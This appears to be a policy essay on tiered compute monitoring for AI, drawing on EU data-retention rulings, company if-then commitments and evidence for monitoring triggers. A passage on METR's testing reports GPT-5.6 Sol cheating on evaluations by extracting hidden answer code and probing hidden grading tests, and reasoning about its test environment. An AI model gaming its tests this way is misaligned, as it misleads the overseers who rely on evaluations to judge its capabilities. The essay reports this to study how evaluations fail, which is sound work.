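Denmark proposed a compromise in the same case, under which the police could use everyone's data against serious crime once companies had lawfully kept it because of a national security threat. For example, if companies were storing all location data because of a terrorist threat, a detective could check where a murder suspect was last Tuesday. The records would already exist, so one more look at them would seem to do little harm.

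The Court of Justice refused, because access normally has to serve the purpose for which companies kept the data, or a more important one. Intelligence services may therefore use data kept for fighting serious crime, but the detective may not use data kept for national security. Otherwise the police could get around the ban on general retention for fighting crime. The detective's powers would also depend on whether the country faced a terrorist threat at the time, which has nothing to do with the murder.

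The Court treats keeping data and looking at it as separate interferences with people's rights, each of which needs its own justification. Retention is an interference even if nobody looks at the data, because somebody could abuse the records and people who know this may speak less freely. Strict access rules therefore cannot make an unlawful retention order lawful.

Access also needs prior approval from a court or an independent body, except in justified emergencies, when the review must follow shortly afterward. Ireland had given this task to a police officer of at least the rank of chief superintendent, assisted by a partly autonomous unit. The Court held that this officer was not a third party, and it had already disqualified public prosecutors for a similar reason. The Irish law also failed to define precisely when access was permitted.

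### When separation lowers the bar

Until 2024, the seriousness of an interference depended mainly on what the data could reveal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Full Court) of 30 April 2024* (2024), usually called *La Quadrature du Net II*, made it also depend on how the data was stored.

The case concerned a French agency, HADOPI, that pursues people who share films and music illegally. Copyright holders collect file sharers' IP addresses and pass them to the agency, which asks internet providers for the names. A user gets two warnings, and after a third violation the agency can refer the case to prosecutors. According to EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025), the agency sends several million automated requests a year. The system seemed unlawful under the 2020 ruling, because companies could keep everyone's IP addresses only for serious purposes and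 most illegal file sharing is a minor offence.

The Court allowed the system on conditions. The law must make companies keep identities, IP addresses and other traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation, so that nobody can combine them into a profile. The interference is then no longer serious, and fighting ordinary crime is enough to justify it. The agency may use the system only to identify the person behind an IP address, and its officials may not track what users do online. An independent body must check the system regularly.

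The judgment also contains the nearest thing in the case law to a tiered procedure. The agency needs no prior approval for the early warnings. As cases against the same person accumulate, officials could link the name to a list of titles that the person has shared, which may reveal something about their private life. A court or independent body must review that link before officials make it, and software alone cannot do the review. Mildebrath and González Vidal add that if the offence is only gross negligence, the reviewer must refuse access that would allow precise conclusions about the person's private life. The Court thus required the extra safeguard because officials would know more about the person, not because the offence had become more dangerous.

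eucrim's *Spotlight ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* describes the ruling as a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. EDRi goes further and calls the conditions tailor-made for the French agency. It doubts that internet providers separate their data as the Court requires, or that governments will make them. It also points out that police now have an incentive to describe a request as harmless, since they can then skip the prior review. A compute scheme with lighter procedures for less intrusive levels would give officials the same temptation to understate the level.

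### The Szpunar Opinion

On 3 September 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed a much larger change in his Opinion on case C-661/24. Advocates General advise the Court on how to decide a case, but their Opinions do not bind the judges. The case concerns a 2022 Belgian law that requires companies to keep certain traffic and location data to combat fraud, malicious use of networks and security breaches. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the Opinion in a press release, *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026).

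Szpunar would apply the 2024 separation argument to all traffic and location data. A government could then order companies to keep everyone's data for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, including fighting ordinary crime, if the companies kept the categories of data separate and nobody could combine them during the retention period. The retention would still have to be strictly necessary. According to Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms*, attention would shift from what data companies keep to how they keep it.

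Szpunar still advises the Court to find Belgium's law incompatible with EU law, because it doesn't require genuine separation and it lets companies decide for themselves, in some circumstances, which data they need and how long to keep it.

His practical argument for the change is that the present rules make companies maintain one set of data for national security, another for serious crime and a third for lesser offences. These sets overlap, which burdens the companies and gives hackers more to steal. The change also has some merit in principle, because the Court objected to general retention largely on the ground that the data could be used to build a detailed profile of almost anyone. If no one can build that profile, part of the objection no longer applies.

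Berthélémy and Lund consider the Opinion a retreat from standards the Court has upheld since 2014. They agree that the current rules are complicated, but they blame the exceptions the Court has already granted and think Szpunar would simplify the law by reducing protection. They also point out that the Court considers keeping data an interference even if no one looks at it. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, likewise warned against using *La Quadrature du Net II* to justify wider retention of traffic and location data.

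Separation is also weaker because the companies still hold all the data. A later government could order them to remove the barriers, and the records of past years would become usable at once. With targeted retention, the data on most people would not exist.

The Court does not appear to have given judgment yet. On 20 November 2026, Berthélémy and Lund were urging it not to follow the Opinion. The judges followed Szpunar's advice in the HADOPI case, so they may do so again. Until they decide, it is safer to assume that separation makes retaining IP addresses easier to justify, and that general retention of other traffic data still requires a national security threat.

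### How far does the analogy with compute go?

The rulings on retention interpret a directive about electronic communications. They bind EU governments that put duties on telephone and internet companies, and they have no force elsewhere. A company that rents out AI chips is not obviously providing a communications service. Wherever the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies, a European compute scheme would still need a basis in law for any restriction of a protected right, and the restriction would have to be proportionate. But no court has yet decided where a list of chip-hours belongs on the Court of Justice's scale.

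A court would probably treat compute monitoring as a minor intrusion, because much of the case law rests on what records reveal about private life. The chip-hours of a company with 60,000 processors don't reveal anyone's health or friendships. Companies do have some protection. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies Limits On NCAs’ Powers To Seize Business Emails*, the Court held on 16 July 2026 that business emails count as protected communications under the Charter. This ruling is much more relevant to an inspector who reads the messages of an AI developer's staff than to an official who reads its usage totals. If monitoring extends to what people type into a model, the Court's reasoning applies almost fully.

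A compute threshold also covers far fewer people than general retention, which takes in practically the whole population, most of whom have no link to the danger. The threshold picks out a small group with the means to build a powerful model. This is closer to targeted retention based on an objective criterion, so a government might be able to justify level 2, with its customer checks and usage records, without showing a national security threat. That argument would weaken if the government lowered the threshold enough for the records to cover ordinary cloud customers.

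A deeper difference is that the Court ranks purposes, whereas tiered compute monitoring would keep one purpose throughout, preventing severe harm from AI, and change the level of monitoring with the evidence. Evidence also matters in the case law, but stronger evidence does not move a purpose up the ranking. Police need a reason to suspect the person whose phone they track in real time, and objective grounds for choosing a district for targeted data retention. If the murder rate doubled, a government could extend targeted retention to more districts, but it still could not keep everyone's data to solve murders.

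Only the national security condition works roughly as a tiered scheme would. The government cannot use the measure until it can show a specific threat, an independent body checks the evidence, and the order expires unless the threat continues. However, the measure is either on or off, whereas the scheme here has four levels. The Court's rule that a more serious interference needs a more important purpose therefore supports having levels, but does not by itself support moving between them whenever an evaluation result changes.

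It is an open question whether a dangerous capability could meet the national security condition. On the Court's reasoning, a general worry that AI may one day become dangerous would not be enough, because it resembles the permanent risk of crime. A confirmed finding that a particular model can break into hospital networks without human help is far more specific. But the Court refers to activities that threaten a country, and a capability is only something that a model could do. A government would have a better case if it could also show that hostile groups had the model or could soon build one like it. Test results alone might persuade a court that the threat was foreseeable, but nobody has tried that argument yet.

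Several of the Court's principles make sense for compute even where they do not bind:

- **Separate decisions on collecting and looking.** The government would have to justify the twelve months for which providers keep usage records at level 2, even if officials never asked to see them.
- **No use for lesser purposes.** If a dangerous capability is the reason for collecting detailed job records, tax inspectors and competition authorities should not be able to search them. Companies would otherwise have good reason to resist every move to a higher level, whatever the evidence about AI.
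- **An outside reviewer.** The agency that wants the data should not approve its own request, and a semi-independent unit inside that agency would not solve the problem.
- **Individual grounds for the closest scrutiny.** Level 4, with inspectors inside a company, resembles real-time tracking. The Court's approach suggests that a government should need evidence about that developer or its models, and that a finding about the industry in general should not suffice.
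- **More safeguards as knowledge accumulates.** A list of customers may be harmless, and so may a list of job times. Once officials combine them with stated purposes and staff names over several years, they may be able to reconstruct a company's research plans. An independent review could come before officials link the records, as in the HADOPI case.

The yes-or-no version of level 3 goes further than the separation that the Court required in 2024, because the authority never holds the records. If the Court adopts Szpunar's view, such designs would have a legal argument as well as a practical one, because separation could make it easier to justify collecting the data. The developer or provider would still hold the underlying evidence, though, and a scheme that relied on separation alone would face the objections that Berthélémy and Lund raise about telephone records.

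## How do if-then commitments work, and have they held?

The Court of Justice's rulings don't cover how evidence about an AI model should move a country between monitoring levels. AI companies have been writing similar rules for themselves, called if-then commitments, since 2023. In September 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, published a primer on them by Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop the idea. A developer promises to apply protective measures Y to any model with capability X, and to delay the model's development or release if the measures aren't ready.

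### A capability named in advance

Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire. His main example is a model that can guide a malicious amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. To make this more exact, he suggests an amateur with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, who would have a better than 10% chance of success with the model's help. A developer whose model crosses this tripwire may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not even keep the model.

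People can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about whether or when the capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year will expect the rule to produce strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive will expect the rule to require little more than regular testing.

People who disagree about timing still have to accept the same test and the same measures, and their disagreement can resurface over whether a particular model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky concedes that evaluators will probably never be able to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, so people who think the danger is large and close may find the approach too lax. He also considers if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, which governments may do better to handle as they notice them.

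### One tripwire in detail

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six tripwires and describes the capability, risk, safeguards and tests for each. A model would cross one of them by dramatically speeding up the discovery of valuable, previously unknown software flaws or of ways to exploit them.

This capability is not clearly dangerous, because software makers could use the same model to find and repair the flaws first, but flaws might be found faster than anyone can repair them. The 2017 NotPetya attack, which relied largely on two exploits, caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Karnofsky thinks annual damage could plausibly reach tens of billions if such exploits became far more common, though he admits that the case for costly precautions is weaker here than for some of his other tripwires.

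As a first safeguard, the developer closely studies how much the model helps attackers and how much it helps defenders before releasing it widely. Depending on the result, the model may need very strong protection against misuse and theft, since state-backed groups might target it.

To test for the capability, the developer could give experienced vulnerability researchers early access to the model, show them how to use it well, and measure whether they find and exploit flaws much faster with it. Karnofsky calls this a "limit eval", meaning the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model passed, he would assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly, even though it might still prove harmless in the real world, because no better test would be available.

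To decide which capabilities deserve a tripwire, Karnofsky looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The threats should also require safeguards that are difficult to put in place, because developers can adopt quick and cheap ones as soon as a risk seems plausible. By that reasoning, level 1 of a monitoring scheme, a register of large clusters, needs no trigger, because it is cheap and officials need it before they can do anything else.

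### When the "then" is monitoring

In Karnofsky's version, the burden falls on the developer of the dangerous model, which can reduce the danger by making the model harder to misuse or steal. Monitoring also affects cloud providers, their large customers and rival developers, none of whom built the model. It can identify who else has enough compute to build a similar model, but it doesn't stop people from misusing the first one. A monitoring rule can therefore only supplement the developer's safeguards, and the information is worth collecting only if somebody can act on it, for instance by testing the next large model before its release.

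A company can promise to restrain itself, but only a government can require its competitors to keep records. A government also can't rely on delay the way a developer can. A developer can hold its model back until the safeguards work, but if officials aren't ready to monitor, developers carry on in the meantime.

Monitoring also needs an exit condition, though company safeguards may not. A model doesn't normally lose a capability, so its developer may have to keep the safeguards for as long as it offers the model. But the danger a capability poses depends partly on conditions outside the model. Karnofsky notes that tight controls on materials and technologies such as DNA synthesis could make biological weapons infeasible even with expert advice. In the earlier hospital example, repairs removed the reason for closer monitoring even though the model was as capable as before. An exit condition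 should therefore depend on the danger as well as the model's test scores.

### A specimen rule

The following rule is an illustration based on the tripwire for software flaws. A legislature would have to justify its own numbers.

1. Trigger: the certifier finds that experienced security researchers who use a particular AI model discover and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software at least three times as fast as similar researchers without it.
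2. Level: monitoring moves from level 1 to level 2, with its customer checks and usage records. The finding does not permit anything more intrusive.
3. Scope: a large customer is one that uses, within any 90 days, at least a tenth of the compute that went into training the tested model. Developers with their own data centres keep the same records.
4. Duration: the higher level begins 30 days after the certifier publishes the finding and lapses after 12 months. The certifier can extend it by up to 12 months at a time, but only by publishing new evidence that such models find serious flaws faster than software makers repair them.
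5. Exit: monitoring returns to level 1 early if the certifier finds in two consecutive quarterly reviews that repairs are keeping pace. Providers then stop collecting the extra records and delete the existing ones once they are 12 months old.

The trigger is set below the level considered dangerous. If experts considered a fivefold speed-up dangerous, a trigger at threefold would give officials some time to react. Karnofsky suggests a similar buffer, starting the measures when tests show that a model is approaching the tripwire.

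The rule's scope depends on the model that triggered it. If that model was trained with 10^26 FLOP, the rule covers anyone who uses 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, which takes about 3,200 chips like those in the first worked example. The threshold is a tenth of the model's training compute because better algorithms will let developers match the model with less compute. At the pace of improvement that Pistillo and colleagues cite, a tenth will be enough after about two and a half years.

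Lawyers would at least be arguing about a number and a published method, though they could still dispute which flaws are "serious" and which researchers are "similar", and the test itself might mislead.

### How precisely companies write their triggers

Company commitments are mostly vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on stating triggers in numbers. Many companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI's trigger for AI that improves itself is more exact. It is met if progress equal to a full model generation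 takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months.

The promised responses are no more precise. No company set a clear numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. Four companies tied for the best score, 50%, on committing to halt development when safeguards fall short. One of them, xAI, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

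These scores measure written policies, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding. SaferAI, which produced the study, helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Still, an outsider checking whether a company has kept its promise has to start from the wording, which is usually too vague to show whether it has.

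### Anthropic drops its pledge

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to publish a policy of this kind. It defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable, and it pledged to pause development and release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains that pledge.

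Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Some stricter measures for more capable models, including protection against theft by state-level hackers, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It also promises a public risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments.

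Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in an accompanying announcement. First, its tests had become hard to interpret. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but these results aren't enough to show that it is high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards for later levels may be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace.

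In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as "rather negative". They think that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Outside review of the risk reports applies only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They add that if collective action is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation.

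On closer study, Williams and Freund came to view Anthropic's new policy more favourably. The old policy had always contained an escape clause, which Anthropic broadened in 2024 to cover cases where competitors went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. This is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it means that the old pledge offered less protection than many people believed.

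Williams and Freund also report that, under the old policy, finding that a model had reached a higher level could have forced Anthropic to stop work, which gave the company a motive not to make that finding. Any trigger has this problem, and the more burdensome the consequence, the stronger the motive. Anthropic's record fits this pattern. In May 2025 it adopted its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards without being certain that its models required them, at what it says was a reasonable cost, but it later withdrew a pledge that could have cost far more.

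One company's history weakly suggests that a move from level 1 to level 2 would withstand pressure better than a promise to pause, because the move mostly means paperwork for large cloud customers. Companies would have much more reason to resist level 4, where inspectors read their code.

### Do triggers move once models reach them?

Some critics suspect that companies will always find a reason why a trigger hasn't quite been met. They suggest that a cautious commitment written in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. They believe models have since done this or come close, and call for "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act as if they had made that promise in 2020. Development would stop until safety researchers agreed on the necessary measures and the companies put them in place. Borderline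 cases would also trigger a pause, because the purpose is to react when a system looks potentially dangerous.

Hindsight weakens this argument, because nobody actually made the 2020 promise and critics can choose its wording now. The companies' own documents are better evidence. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks. The final policy, published the following month, left the thresholds out.

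Anthropic lists several milder changes in its changelog. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and adapt without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company made this a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing, because it had concluded that the ability, at the level first considered, didn't require those safeguards. In May 2025, the month it adopted ASL-3, it narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders. Version 3.0 also dropped a trigger for models that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The remaining trigger for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

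Karnofsky and Anthropic reply that they always expected to revise these commitments. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky described the work as experimenting and prototyping, and warned that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived after a year or two. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and a later edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. Karnofsky is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic's president and led the work on version 3.0. But the reply has merit, because keeping a trigger that turns out to measure something harmless wastes effort and makes people take the other triggers less seriously.

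A company that can revise its commitments to correct a mistake can also revise them to escape an obligation. As Stelling and colleagues observe, outsiders can't easily tell which it has done unless the company publishes its reasons. Anthropic did so for version 3.0 of its policy. The timing of a revision can also help outsiders judge. Anthropic says it changed its policy before its models reached the higher levels, whereas xAI removed thresholds that its model had already passed. A monitoring rule could therefore apply any revised trigger only to models whose tests begin after the revision. A certifier halfway through assessing a model would have to finish under the old wording.

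### Would a law hold better?

An essay in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes three ways to enforce if-then commitments. Companies can make them voluntarily, the law can hold companies to commitments they write themselves, or the government can write the commitments. The essay favours the second option. It argues that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises nobody enforces, and that a legislature that waits for a model to cross a tripwire may then need 24 months to pass a law. It also argues that fixing particular triggers in law would be premature, because nobody knows enough yet about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

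California has since taken the middle course. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The penalty is small for companies of this size. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, the maximum fine would pay for little more than one day of a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations. A company can also weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version.

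The middle course would not work for monitoring, because no company can write rules for its competitors' records, so the government would have to write the trigger. This would remove two weaknesses of company promises. The certifier would decide whether a model had met the trigger, instead of the developer that stands to lose from the finding. Complying also would not put a developer behind its domestic competitors, since they would have the same duties. Foreign developers could still gain an advantage, but record-keeping would slow a company down far less than a pause.

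But a vague trigger would still be vague once written into law, and people would still have reasons to interpret it in their own favor. Developers would prefer a finding that nothing has changed. An agency that gains data and staff at the higher monitoring level might prefer the opposite finding, and might be slow to accept that repairs are keeping pace with new flaws.

A statute could also lock in the wrong test, a concern raised in the essay. It could reduce that risk by setting the levels, scope, time limits and exit condition while leaving the certifier to publish and update the detailed test. The certifier would then hold much of the power that companies now have to reinterpret their own triggers.

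## What evidence should count as a trigger?

A certifier who writes the detailed test for a trigger must first decide what to measure. The test could measure how much compute a developer used, how a model performs in capability evaluations, how much it helps people in a controlled trial, or the harm people have already done with it. Each kind of evidence in this list shows danger more directly than the one before it, but arrives later. The last column of the table is an illustration that uses the four monitoring levels.

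| Evidence | When it arrives | What it shows | How it can mislead | What it could justify alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute used** | Before training, from the developer's plans | A developer has the means to build a powerful model | Harmless large models, dangerous small ones | Level 1 and a duty to test the model |
| **Capability evaluations** | Once a version of the model exists | The model can do certain tasks under test conditions | Cheating, leaked answers, tests that are too easy | Level 2 |
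| **Controlled trials with people** | Months after the model exists | How much the model helps people like the participants | Too few participants, outdated models | Level 2, or level 3 with a matching evaluation |
| **Real incidents** | After an attack or a near miss | Somebody has used or nearly used the capability | Unclear role of AI, incidents nobody reports | Level 2 at once, level 4 for a developer directly involved |

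Compute is the only evidence available before the model exists. But Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. If crossing a compute threshold were enough to deepen monitoring, the industry's ordinary growth would trigger it whether or not any model was dangerous. Training compute also misses most of the gains from improvements made after training, which can equal the effect of multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a compute threshold may overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only harmless abilities. Compute therefore works better as a first filter than as a trigger for deeper monitoring.

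### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping researchers find software flaws three times as fast, while a risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that a risk threshold might forbid an AI system from raising the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already have risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

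An invented example shows how the two are connected. Suppose 20 criminal groups try to shut down a hospital network each year, and each has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If a legislature tolerates an increase of five percentage points, to 7%, an AI model may raise each group's chance to about 0.36%:

1 − (1 − 0.0036)^20 ≈ 0.07

The capability threshold is then a model that makes an attack 3.6 times as likely to succeed, which evaluators can at least try to test. But if 100 groups attempt an attack, each group's chance of success can rise only to about 0.16% within the same tolerance, so the threshold falls to 1.6 times. Evaluators can't find out how many groups there are by testing the model.

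Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, partly because a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself later that a risk is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low ones. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The same approach could be used to decide when to increase monitoring. Risk estimates matter more when deciding whether to relax it, as in the hospital example.

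*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion about a model. This standard makes equal sense for capability thresholds.

### One model, three scores

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, obtained three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It gave the model a set of more than 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR uses the results to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

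The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the cheating attempts are excluded, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

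If a rule raised the monitoring level at a time horizon of 50 hours, whether GPT-5.6 Sol met the trigger would depend on the scoring method. The rule would have to specify how to score cheating before anyone ran the test. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring ordinary programming skill, but less sense for a trigger about cyberattacks, because a model that exploits flaws in its test environment has shown some of the skill in question.

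METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but part of the evidence came from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. Models may recognise tests more often as training continues, and the results can be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

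Some tests also stop being informative because models score too well on them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's later model Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built a second benchmark from 20 newer flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Karnofsky notes that easy tests are useful mainly for reassurance, so evaluators could use them to clear most models and save the difficult tests for the rest.

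Even good tests may detect a dangerous capability late. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and assume that tests can understate it but never exaggerate it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every point on the scale, the chance of detecting that a model has passed a threshold is

P = 1 − e^(−r × d)

Here d is the model's distance past the threshold and r is the sensitivity of the tests. With r = 1, the chance of detection is 39% when the model is half a unit past the threshold, 63% at one unit and 86% at two. The tests will almost always miss a model that has only just crossed the threshold. If no test covers the first unit above the threshold, the chance of detection there is zero, however good the easier and harder tests are.

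Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of real tests will usually be hard to measure, so the formula can't predict how late a certifier would be. The formula still supports setting a trigger below the level considered dangerous, as the specimen rule does with its threefold speed-up.

### A trial with 153 novices

A controlled trial can show whether people achieve more with a model than without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such trial, of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked in a biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The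 other 76 had the internet but no AI.

Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The trial centered on three tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with very different effects. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

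Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula for a one-sided test at the 5% level, a trial would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the other group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). More skilled users might have benefited more, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube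 as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their findings as a worst-case estimate.

If a trigger required AI to double novices' success rate, this trial could not show whether the models met it. A certifier would be wrong to treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of no danger, or to treat the 1.4 estimate as an established effect. A rule that relies on trials should therefore specify a minimum trial size and what happens if the result is inconclusive.

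Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released two new models before the sessions ended. A trial is therefore more useful for confirming or ending a provisional move to a higher level than for starting one.

### Incidents as evidence

A real attack removes any doubt that someone would use the capability, but waiting for one means accepting the first harm. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for escalating AI incidents and tested them on ten real cases. The criteria drew on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. The researchers applied them in sequence to each incident, asking whether they would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time.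 They then varied the details to see when the answer would change. Under the criteria, five incidents would have led to escalation, defined as international coordination, two to an alert, and three to no international response.

The criteria worked well for severe single events in which AI had a clear role, such as a cyber-espionage campaign by state-sponsored attackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code. They worked less well for harm that builds up over many smaller incidents. At the peak, users of the image generator in xAI's Grok made about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but a single image might count as only a minor or moderate incident. This case still met the criteria because one of them groups incidents with the same cause. But the harm did not reach the required severity in any category of the numerical scale, so the result depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

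It can also be unclear whether AI contributed at all. Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, but nobody confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The case triggered no response under the criteria.

Gomez and colleagues found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 usually require companies to report an incident only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may notice the theft but is unlikely to see what the thief does next. International health rules, by contrast, require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would likewise escalate before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action,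 and no single organisation can see both the cause and the result. They also favour mandatory reporting, because developers see most of the early signs and have the least reason to disclose them.

The study covers only ten incidents, and the same team designed and applied the criteria, so other assessors might reach different results. Its criteria also measure the need for countries to coordinate, not whether closer compute monitoring would help. The Grok images may justify action against the service, but knowing who rents 10,000 chips would do little to address them. An incident should raise the monitoring level only if it reveals a capability that other large compute users could soon reproduce. The theft of a leading model's parameters could qualify before anyone uses them, although monitors would then have to look for customers with enough compute to run the model at scale.

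### What a positive result is worth

How much a test result proves depends on the test's error rates and on how common dangerous models are. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of the models tested are dangerous, and that a test detects 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe models. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous is therefore

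80 ÷ (80 + 90) ≈ 47%

A second independent test flags 64 of the 80 dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. After two positive results, the chance that a model is dangerous is 64 ÷ 73, or about 88%. After a single negative result, it is 20 ÷ 830, or about 2.4%.

What these results justify depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Closer monitoring has positive expected value if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

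where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, B is the net benefit of monitoring if it is, and C is the cost if it isn't. At 47%, the benefit has to be only slightly larger than the cost. Because level 2 is a light burden, one positive result could justify it for a few months while evaluators run another test. At 88%, a benefit one seventh the size of the cost is enough, and level 3 becomes easier to defend. At 2.4%, the benefit would have to be about 40 times the cost, so a negative result gives little reason to move up a level.

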